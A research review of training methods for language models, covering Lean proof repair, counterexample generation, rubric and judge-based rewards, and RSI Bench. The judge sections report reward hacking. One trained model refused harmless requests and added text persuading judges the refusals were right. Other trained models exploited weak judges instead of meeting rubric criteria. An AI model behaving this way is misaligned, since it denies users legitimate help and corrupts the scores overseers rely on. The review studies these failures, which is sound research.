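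Repair improved the results further. With 32 attempts per problem, the 32B model solved 88.1% of the 244 MiniF2F test problems without repair and 90.4% when it could repair each failed proof twice. On PutnamBench, a set of harder problems from a university competition, repair raised the number solved from 43 to 57.

The MiniF2F comparison gives repair an advantage, because 32 attempts with two repairs each can produce up to 96 proofs. Without repair, the model solved 89.8% of the problems with 64 proofs and 90.5% with 128, so repair did about as well as starting afresh for the same number of proofs. Repair may still have used less computation, since an attempt and its repairs shared a limit of 40,000 tokens, while each fresh proof could take up to 30,000.

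Other results give stronger evidence for repair. When Lin and colleagues allowed five repairs and a longer context, accuracy reached 92.7% with at most 192 proofs per problem. Fresh proofs alone reached 91.0% with 256 per problem and 92.2% with 8,192. Removing the error messages lowered accuracy significantly, so the model was using them. On PutnamBench, extra attempts would probably not have added 14 problems, because in a later test of the same model by Li, Tian and Wang, going from 64 to 256 fresh attempts added only nine.

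### Repair compared with fresh attempts

Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, tested proof repair in two models they had not trained for it: Qwen3.6-27B, a general model with its long reasoning mode switched off, and the specialised DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. For each of 167 difficult MiniF2F problems (137 for DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B), they took one of the model's failed proofs, varied the contents of the next prompt, and gave the model four tries with each version.

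| Added to the theorem | Solved by Qwen, of 167 | Solved by DeepSeek-Prover, of 137 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for a correct proof (fresh attempt) | 45 | 34 |
| Request and notice of an earlier failure | 33 | 35 |
| The same, with the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The same, with the failed proof and its error message | 40 | 12 |
| The same, with the failed proof and another problem's error message | 27 | 12 |
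| The same, with the error message but no proof | 41 | 30 |
| The same, with a failed proof of another theorem | 42 | 33 |

Including a failed proof of the same theorem in the prompt hurt the models' performance. Qwen copied the failed proof exactly in 16.6% of tries and DeepSeek-Prover in 60.8%. A failed proof of a different theorem had no such effect, so the extra Lean code in the prompt did not cause the harm. Verma found the same anchoring on failed attempts in small programming models.

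The right error message recovered most of the drop in Qwen's success rate and helped more than a message from another problem. But Qwen still did only roughly as well as it did on a fresh attempt. Much of the benefit came from 50 problems whose failed proofs used the syntax of Lean 3, an older version of the language. On those, the error message raised the number solved from 8 to 25.

DeepSeek-Prover gained nothing from its error messages, perhaps because its knowledge of Mathlib was out of date. Every name reported as unknown in its original failed proofs had been valid in the 2024 version of the library. If the model had never seen the replacements, learning that the old names didn't exist would have been of little use.

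In a longer experiment, the models made up to 64 attempts at each of 11 problems. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs when the prompt accumulated failed proofs and error messages, and in 62.8% when each attempt started afresh. With so few problems, that difference could be due to chance. DeepSeek-Prover's success rate rose from 24.5% to 75.3% with fresh attempts, a difference much less likely to be due to chance. The accumulated prompts were also far longer. With a total budget of 200,000 tokens, fresh attempts led by 25.9 percentage points for Qwen and 73.5 for DeepSeek-Prover.

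These results do not contradict those for Goedel-Prover-V2, which was trained to repair proofs. In programming, Gehring and colleagues similarly found that the larger Llama model used test results much better after reinforcement learning. How a system handles the record of its earlier attempts may also matter. Li and Li cite a 2026 study in which repeated refinement beat fresh attempts. That study used stronger models that could search the library, and its system did not simply keep every raw failure in the prompt.

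### Training on repairs

Li, Tian and Wang trained provers specifically to repair proofs. Each training example paired a failed proof and its error messages with an analysis of the failure and a correct proof. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first analyses. The trained models then generated more examples by repairing their own failed proofs, and Lean checked every correction.

At test time, the system chooses at random between writing a new proof and repairing any earlier failure. A repair prompt contains one failed proof and its errors, not the whole history. Let *d* be the chance that a fresh proof succeeds and *r* the chance that a repair does. With *n* attempts, the chances of solving the problem are roughly

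$$P_{\text{fresh}} = 1-(1-d)^n, \qquad P_{\text{mixed}} = 1-(1-d)^{H_n}(1-r)^{\,n-H_n}$$

where H_n = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n is the average number of fresh proofs in the mixed strategy. For 64 attempts, H_n is about 4.7. If *d* is 0.5% and *r* is 2%, mixing in repairs raises the chance of success from 27% to about 70%. If *r* is smaller than *d*, repairs lower it. The formula treats every failed proof as equally repairable, but it explains why repair helps most on hard problems, where fresh proofs almost never succeed.

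The table shows results for the 32B version of Goedel-Prover-V2. "Guided search" uses a second network to choose which failure to repair.

| PutnamBench problems solved | 64 proofs | 128 proofs | 256 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, fresh attempts | 32 | 38 | 41 |
| More training on complete proofs, fresh attempts | 28 | 37 | 44 |
| Training on repairs, random search | 63 | 80 | 104 |
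| Training on repairs, guided search | 63 | 82 | 110 |

The gain is large, and random search with 256 proofs processed about as many tokens in total as fresh attempts did. But the last two rows differ from the others in both training and test procedure. A better comparison for the training alone is Goedel-Prover-V2's own repair mode, which solved 86 problems with 184 attempts of up to three proofs each. By that standard, the new training still helped, though by much less than 110 against 44 suggests. (Much larger systems are far ahead of all of these. The same paper lists one, Aleph, with 668 problems solved.)

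Some errors were much easier to repair than others. On hard MiniF2F problems, the trained model fixed about 4% of errors in which Lean could not supply a structure the proof needed, but only 0.07% of `linarith` failures, though these made up a quarter of the errors in its training data. A failed `linarith` may mean that the whole approach is wrong, whereas an unknown name often needs a local fix.

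*Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Chess and colleagues, 2026) created training data by breaking correct proofs. It swapped one theorem for a similar one, replaced one tactic with another (such as `nlinarith` with `linarith`), or had a language model rewrite some of the lines. This produced about 260,000 broken proofs with known corrections. Fine-tuning on them raised the share of broken proofs that a 4B Qwen model could repair in one try from 1.1% to 27.4%. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B repaired 26.8% without such training.

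The test proofs contained the same artificial kinds of error as the training proofs, and most could be corrected with a small edit. A prover's own failed proofs may need more than that. When Wang and colleagues gave the 8B Goedel model real failed proofs by one prover, it usually wrote a new proof from scratch. In programming, Kumar and colleagues' imitation-trained model was similarly good at repairing other models' mistakes but not its own. Wang and colleagues did not test whether their training helps a model prove more theorems.

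### Learning that a statement is false

A mathematician also needs to recognise false statements. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples. They removed one assumption from known theorems to make 4,707 false statements, and a language model wrote a Python checker for each. Given a proposed counterexample, the checker tests whether the remaining assumptions hold and the conclusion fails. Humans audited 177 of the checkers' verdicts and found 97.7% correct.

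The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 1,000 counterexamples, then applied GRPO with one of two rewards. One reward gave partial credit for each assumption that held, while the other depended only on whether the conclusion failed, apart from a penalty for unreadable answers. They also gave the model 347 true theorems, for which the correct response was that no counterexample exists.

| Qwen3-4B | Valid counterexamples to false statements (%) | True theorems recognised (%) |
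|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30 | 27 |
| After fine-tuning | 35 | 0 |
| Then GRPO with partial credit | 50 | 34 |
| Then GRPO without partial credit | 50 | 65 |

Every statement in the training data was false, so fine-tuning taught the model to produce something that looked like a counterexample for any statement. The reward with partial credit preserved some of this behavior because a wrong counterexample could still earn up to 0.35, while declining to give one was penalized by 0.20. The other reward gave zero for both, so it did not favor a wrong counterexample over declining.

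The model trained without partial credit declined on only 10% of false statements, so its results on the 347 true theorems did not come from always declining. It had learned to distinguish true statements from false ones to some extent. The advantage of training without partial credit was less consistent when the prompt asked directly whether a theorem was true.

The study used Python instead of Lean. It cites *Learning to Disprove* (2026), which removed assumptions from Mathlib theorems to make about 575,000 variants and used Lean to check the results.

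### From informal mathematics to Lean

A model can be very good at mathematics and still fail almost completely in Lean. *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 theorems in mathematical analysis, half at undergraduate level and half from doctoral qualifying exams. For each theorem, models wrote one proof in ordinary mathematical language, which GPT-5.5 graded, and made 32 attempts at a proof in Lean.

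| Theorems proved, of 100 per level | Informal, undergraduate | Informal, doctoral | Lean, undergraduate | Lean, doctoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90 | 75 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 85 | 66 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 66 | 42 | 1 | 0 |

A model may grade informal proofs too leniently, but the gap would still be very large even if half of the accepted proofs were wrong. GPT-5.5 had the best Lean scores, 16% and 5% with eight attempts.

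The models had to write each Lean proof without running it or searching Mathlib. Many failed proofs cited nonexistent theorems or got the name of a real one wrong. A human writing Lean from memory would make such mistakes too, so part of the gap reflects the lack of these tools.

Practice with Lean also seems to matter. Nemotron-3-Nano, a small model trained on many Lean proofs, proved four of the undergraduate theorems, more than GLM-5.1 or the much larger Qwen model. The models differ in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

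Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, tried to separate mathematical knowledge from skill in Lean. Their benchmark has 321 advanced problems, most with a Lean statement. Many also have a multiple-choice question about which theorem or idea is most useful, and some have a version that requires only the final answer.

| Accuracy (%) | Choosing the useful idea | Final answer | Proof in Lean |
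|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.9 | 64.2 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.0 | 66.7 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, base | 53.1 | 25.9 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, after reinforcement learning | 33.9 | 37.0 | 11.3 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 21.2 | 4.9 | 10.6 |

GPT-5.4 and Goedel-Prover-SFT, an older specialised prover, had the same score in Lean, apparently for opposite reasons. GPT-5.4 usually knew which idea to use but could not turn it into a valid proof. Goedel-Prover-SFT's multiple-choice score was close to guessing, if each question had five options as the published example does. This doesn't prove that it lacked the knowledge, because its specialised training may have left it unable to answer ordinary questions.

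The DeepSeek-Prover results show that training on Lean can also affect performance on informal mathematics. The model did better on final-answer questions and worse on multiple-choice questions, though both changes could partly reflect how well it followed each question format.

Yuan and colleagues also put the correct multiple-choice answer in the prompt as a hint. The hint helped two general DeepSeek models but hurt two specialised Goedel provers. Informal knowledge therefore helps with formal proof only if the model can connect the two, and narrow training on Lean seems to weaken that ability.

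Tools close some of the gap. Codex, a coding agent running GPT-5.4, could search the library and run Lean, and it proved 21 theorems that GPT-5.4 alone had not. Most of its proofs were short, often because it had found a Mathlib theorem that covered most of the argument. In a separate test, Lean's error messages helped two models fix syntax and other local mistakes, but the proofs then tended to fail because their arguments were unfinished.

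A prover's success also depends on how a problem uses the library. Experts rewrote 30 of the problems in a mathematically equivalent form. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six of them only in the original form and none only in the new form. Yuan and colleagues interpret this as sensitivity to presentation, but an equivalent statement can be harder to prove in Lean. One of the rewritten problems describes a set of points as the smallest convex set containing a triangle's corners, whereas the original gave an explicit formula. A proof of the new version may first have to show that the two descriptions agree.

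The same difficulty appears when Mathlib changes. The ProofNet benchmark originally spelled out the definition of a "perfect" set, a notion from topology, while a later version uses Mathlib's definition. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that a mathematician can move freely between the two, but in Lean someone must first prove that they are equivalent. A model trained on one version of the library may therefore do worse with another, even though the mathematics is the same.

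### Checked proofs in late 2026

More recent systems have written formal proofs on a far larger scale. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents mainly had to express existing mathematics formally. GLM-5.1 failed to do this for much shorter proofs.

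In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check (Xena Project, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*, 2026). A proof checker would reject an argument that depended on such an error, unless the formal statement contained it too.

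Formal proof has also become more practical for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes machine-checkable proofs that Claude wrote about 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found. Each proof covers only the properties stated in it. For example, the proof for one library rules out crashes from memory errors in single-threaded test programs, for inputs up to a set size.

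These results show that the weak Lean scores on MA-ProofBench and MathAdv did not reflect a lasting limit of language models. We can learn little from them about which training made the difference, because a finished proof doesn't show how the model learned to write it. The developers may have rewarded the models for checked proofs, trained them mainly on informal mathematics and programming, or relied on many agents with access to a proof checker. To measure transfer, researchers would need to train copies of one model with the same amount of computation, some on informal mathematics and others on Lean, and then test every copy on both, with the same tools and number of attempts.

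## Tasks that no program can check

Lean can check a proof because someone has stated the theorem exactly. Nobody can state as exactly what makes a short story good or medical advice sound, so training on such tasks needs a substitute for the checker. An older substitute is a reward model trained on human preferences, which even improved coding in Yin and colleagues' experiments. But these reward models need many human comparisons and, as Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards*, often learn superficial preferences, such as for longer answers. Newer methods have a language model score answers against a list of criteria, train a judge to imitate a stronger one, or use the probability that the model gives to a reference answer.

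### A rubric reward, step by step

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer. In the method that Gunjal and colleagues propose, a language model writes a rubric for each question and labels every criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The labels determine the weights. Suppose a parent asks how to treat a young child's fever, and the judge, another language model, compares one answer with this invented rubric:

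| Criterion | Label | Weight | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says which symptoms need urgent care | Essential | 1.0 | Met |
| Gives the correct paracetamol dose for the child's weight | Important | 0.7 | Not met |
| Suggests plenty of fluids | Optional | 0.3 | Met |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | Pitfall | 0.9 | Met |

If w_j is the weight of criterion *j* and c_j is 1 when the judge considers it met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

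$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}=\frac{1.0+0.3+0.9}{2.9}\approx 0.76$$

GRPO then compares this reward with those of other answers to the same question.

The reward can be too high because the judge makes a mistake or because the rubric is incomplete. If the answer only tells the parent to give "the right dose" and the judge accepts that as a dose, the reward rises to 1. A more careful judge would correct that verdict. If another answer meets all four criteria but adds that antibiotics bring down any fever, every verdict is right and the reward is still 1, because no criterion covers the false claim. A better judge applying the same rubric can't fix this.

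Gunjal and colleagues created rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on these questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring its answers against the rubrics. In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10, instead of the score being a weighted sum over the criteria. Compared with training on a judge's score without a rubric, this produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA.

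In a second experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge received besides the answer | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8 |
| A rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9 |

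A reference answer alone and a rubric alone each added about 8 points, and a rubric based on the reference answer added 12. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat the reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points. In the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini graded the model's answers both in training and on the test, so a model that had learned to exploit its grading mistakes would also have scored higher on the test.

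### Better judges and incomplete rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates wrong verdicts by the judge from faults in the rubrics. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical or science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as judge. A panel of three frontier models from different companies then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. In a preliminary check, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of medical criteria and 24% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B disagreed on about 8% of each.

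Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly accepted by the training judge were rejected by all three panel members. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The model was increasingly learning to satisfy the judge instead of the criteria. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

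The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims that an answer only implied, and accepted answers that were on the right topic but missed the specific point.

A developer without a panel can look for the same problem in the model's own probabilities. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers *o* with the rubric *C* in its prompt, then measured how probable those answers were without it:

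$$\Delta=\operatorname{mean}\big[\ell(o\mid x)-\ell(o\mid x,C)\big]$$

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. A Δ near zero means the model answers question *x* much as it would if it could see the rubric. In all four runs, Δ closely followed the panel's rewards (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. GPT-4o-mini's rewards kept rising almost to the end, so they couldn't be used to decide when to stop training.

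The stronger judge did not make up for what the rubrics left out. After medical training with that judge, the panel of three models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but chose the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

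The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, while only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or avoiding a fault. A rubric can list the facts an answer should mention, but not every way the answer could be wrong. This explanation rests on a correlation from single training runs, and the panel's opinions without a rubric aren't ground truth either. Still, HealthBench also gives 76.1% of its weight to content that should be present, so the gains Gunjal and colleagues found there may partly reflect longer answers.

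Several 2026 papers propose remedies or ways to test them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant known biases in a judge to see when a model starts to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi report that models took between 68 and 478 training steps to start exploiting the biases, and never exploited two of the eight. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides some criteria at random at each step, which makes a fixed list harder to exploit but can't supply a missing criterion. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs the rubrics before training.

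### Stories judged by their author

A model can also judge its own writing. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) first tested whether models have a generation-verification gap when writing stories. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each wrote several stories for a prompt, compared every pair and chose the story that won most often. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single, unselected ones more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8B model.

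They then trained Qwen3-4B with a frozen copy of itself as the judge. A story's reward is the share of the other stories in its group that it beats on a given criterion. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally. Changing the criteria is meant to stop the model from exploiting any one of them for long.

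With a fixed rubric and absolute scores, improvement levelled off within a few hundred steps, while the new method kept improving past 1,000. On FictionBench, the fixed-rubric method beat the untrained model in 57.5% of comparisons, and the new method beat it in 73.9%. On another writing benchmark, the two methods scored almost the same, 80.3 and 80.9, up from 77.0 before training. Human readers preferred the new method's stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. That is good evidence that a model's own judgment can improve its writing, but it doesn't show how much the changing criteria contributed.

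### Judges that reason

Giving a judge time to reason might make it harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using gpt-oss-120b's scores as a stand-in for true quality. They trained small Qwen3 models as judges to predict those scores, which ranged from 0 to 9. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. The judges then supplied the rewards for training three other models, and gpt-oss-120b scored the results.

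| Small judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b (100 = perfect) | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the models it trained |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell late in training |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell late in training |
| 8B, reasoning, without examples from gpt-oss-120b | 86.0 | Stayed low |
| 4B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Kept rising |

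A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted what happened when the judge was used in training. The 14B judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b more often than the 4B reasoning judge did, but the models trained with it learned to exploit it.

The rising scores were misleading too. The researchers read more than 100 outputs from an 8B Llama model trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that it consistently refused harmless requests and added text to persuade the judge that refusing was correct. This worked on gpt-oss-120b even after they rewrote the judge's instructions to guard against it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where the model beat the baseline 89.6% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5.

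The 4B judge had learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b, so it may have learned the same weaknesses, which would explain why models trained against it could fool both. A stronger judge is therefore not always a reliable check on a weaker one. A developer who looked only at the scores would have concluded that the training had worked very well. Huang and colleagues had found that a judge without written reasoning was harder to fool, but they tested judges on mathematics with known answers.

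### The probability of a reference answer

If someone has written a good answer to each question, training can do without a judge. Gupta and Joshi describe two such methods. In VeriFree, the model writes its reasoning *z* about question *x*, and the reward is the probability that it would then give the reference answer *y\**. If that is the only correct answer, the reward is the same on average as sampling an answer *y* and checking for an exact match:

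$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,z)}\big[\mathbf{1}(y=y^*)\big]=\pi(y^*\mid x,z)$$

The method also gives a signal when the model would rarely produce the exact answer. But the probability of a long answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so one unlikely token can make it very small. Ten tokens at 90% each have a joint probability of 35%, and lowering just one of them to 1% cuts this to 0.4%. RLPR, the other method, rewards the average token probability instead, which in this example falls only from 90% to 81%.

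For general questions, RLPR's reward ranked a right response above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based matcher and 69% for a judge model. Both methods can still give too little credit to a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference. They also depend on outside information, since someone has to supply the reference answers. They suit questions with a definite answer better than requests for a poem.

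### Grading informal proofs

Proofs in ordinary mathematical language have a definite standard of correctness, but no program can apply it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader for such proofs. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and had mathematicians grade a sample. A complete proof scored 1, one with minor errors or gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. They then used reinforcement learning to train the grader to list a proof's faults and give a score *s′*. The reward was 1 − |*s′* − *s*|, where *s* is the mathematicians' score.

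The grader could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for invented reasons. Mathematicians therefore also graded some of its analyses, and the researchers used these grades to train a second grader that checks whether the reported faults are real. Multiplying the first grader's reward by the second grader's score raised the quality of the first grader's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96. The second grader also measured this improvement, so the figure may be too favourable.

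The finished grader then supplied the rewards for a model that writes proofs. When asked to assess its own proofs, this model tended to call them correct even if the grader easily found flaws. To counter this, the training reward combines a score for the proof with one for the model's assessment of it:

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1-|s'-s|\big)\,m$$

Here *s* is the grader's score for the proof, *s′* is the model's own score, and *m* is the quality of its analysis. A flawed proof with *s* = 0 earns nothing if the model calls it perfect, but up to 0.24 if the model correctly explains what is wrong. A correct proof that the model recognises as correct can earn the full reward of 1.

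As the proofs improved, the grader needed new training examples with subtler mistakes. To score each new proof, the researchers had the grader analyse it many times and then check the faults it had reported. The proof received the lowest score that any analysis gave it if enough of the analyses giving that score held up. If no reported fault held up, the proof received a 1. Unclear cases went to experts or were left out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely.

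This comes close to the experiment that Wu and Raghunathan did not run, which would train a verifier on answers with known verdicts and then use it to reward answers without them. Mathematicians graded the final contest proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own judgment. The model solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam university competition, where the best human score was 90. It used a lot of computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem, checking each 64 times and refining the best for up to 16 rounds. Without a comparison model trained only on human grades, we can't tell how much the automatic grades added. Success with proofs also doesn't show that the method would work for fiction, where experts may disagree about what is good.

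### Factual knowledge

Song and colleagues found almost no generation-verification gap on factual questions. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) found a gap, but only for facts that the model has partly learned.

Researchers fine-tuned eight open models on sentences stating invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models consistently learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, though the gap between the two abilities shrank with further training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answer faded faster than the ability to recognise it.

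Larger commercial models showed the same pattern with real facts. They could both produce and recognise well-documented facts, such as recent stock prices, but could do neither for the least documented ones, such as old lottery numbers. The gap between producing and recognising appeared for facts between these extremes, such as basketball scores from around 2013. GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, 87% of those it accepted would be right. But the researchers supplied the wrong scores, and a model may find its own mistakes more convincing, which could explain why Song and colleagues saw so little benefit.

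When Davidson and colleagues trained models on an updated answer to a question, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct. A loop that trained on accepted answers could therefore teach a model outdated facts again. Making the commercial models reason for longer did not meaningfully improve their factual answers or their overall accuracy at checking them.

### Do checkable and uncheckable abilities rise together?

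If judges are this easy to fool, abilities that only judges can score might fall behind those that programs can check. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues instead that every ability the company can measure, including code quality and success on open-ended tasks, has "followed the same curve". Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026.

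A Claude model decided which sessions counted as successes, so the trend depends partly on how reliable that judge is. The term "open-ended" also describes the request more than the result. In the company's example, Claude investigated why training jobs were crashing, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix, and a computer can test all of these.

Anthropic also tested research judgment, using 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Models proposed a next step without seeing what happened later, and a Claude judge that was given the outcome compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. The company's best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20%. This suggests that the judge doesn't simply favour models over researchers, but also that the 64%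 reflects the choice of difficult moments, so the rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone.

Even if the two kinds of ability rise together, this may be because developers train for both, not because one causes the other. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training an instruction-tuned model on mathematics helped it much less with open-ended requests than training on chat did.

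In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects models to become central to AI development without setting off runaway progress. Progress would accelerate only if each model brought larger improvements than the last, with no growing friction. Lambert argues that agents are good at improving one number, such as a model's error on a test set, but that the best researchers make many ideas work together. A better number also doesn't guarantee a more useful model. Lambert thinks models have mostly stalled at writing because people want conflicting things. This argument about where progress will slow has little measurement behind it, and the results from Motwani and colleagues show that writing can still improve, at least in a small model.

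### RSI Bench

Some evidence on AI research comes from a benchmark that Scale AI released on 2 December 2026. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe 45 tasks from ten areas of AI development, such as choosing training data or making a model run faster. Each task gives an agent a working solution, a validation script and up to 12 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip. A hidden test then measures how far the agent has moved from the starting score towards the best possible one:

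$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\text{result}-\text{baseline}}{\text{best possible}-\text{baseline}}$$

If the original solution solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the score is 100 × 63/89 ≈ 71. Results below the baseline receive negative scores.

GPT-6.2 Astra did best of 13 models, closing 29.7% of the gap on average, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pretraining tasks, perhaps partly because 12 hours on one chip allows only small experiments. The best possible score may be unattainable, so 29.7% doesn't mean that agents are 30% of the way to building their successors. The scale also doesn't show how well a human researcher would do with the same budget.

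The benchmark measures how well agents do AI research, not whether a model improves by training on its own output. It also can't show whether uncheckable abilities improve as fast as checkable ones, because every task has a numerical score. The agents could run the validation script as often as they liked, so a missing verifier doesn't explain their low scores. Yi and Gosai attribute many of the failures to agents stopping early, testing the wrong ideas or looking for shortcuts.
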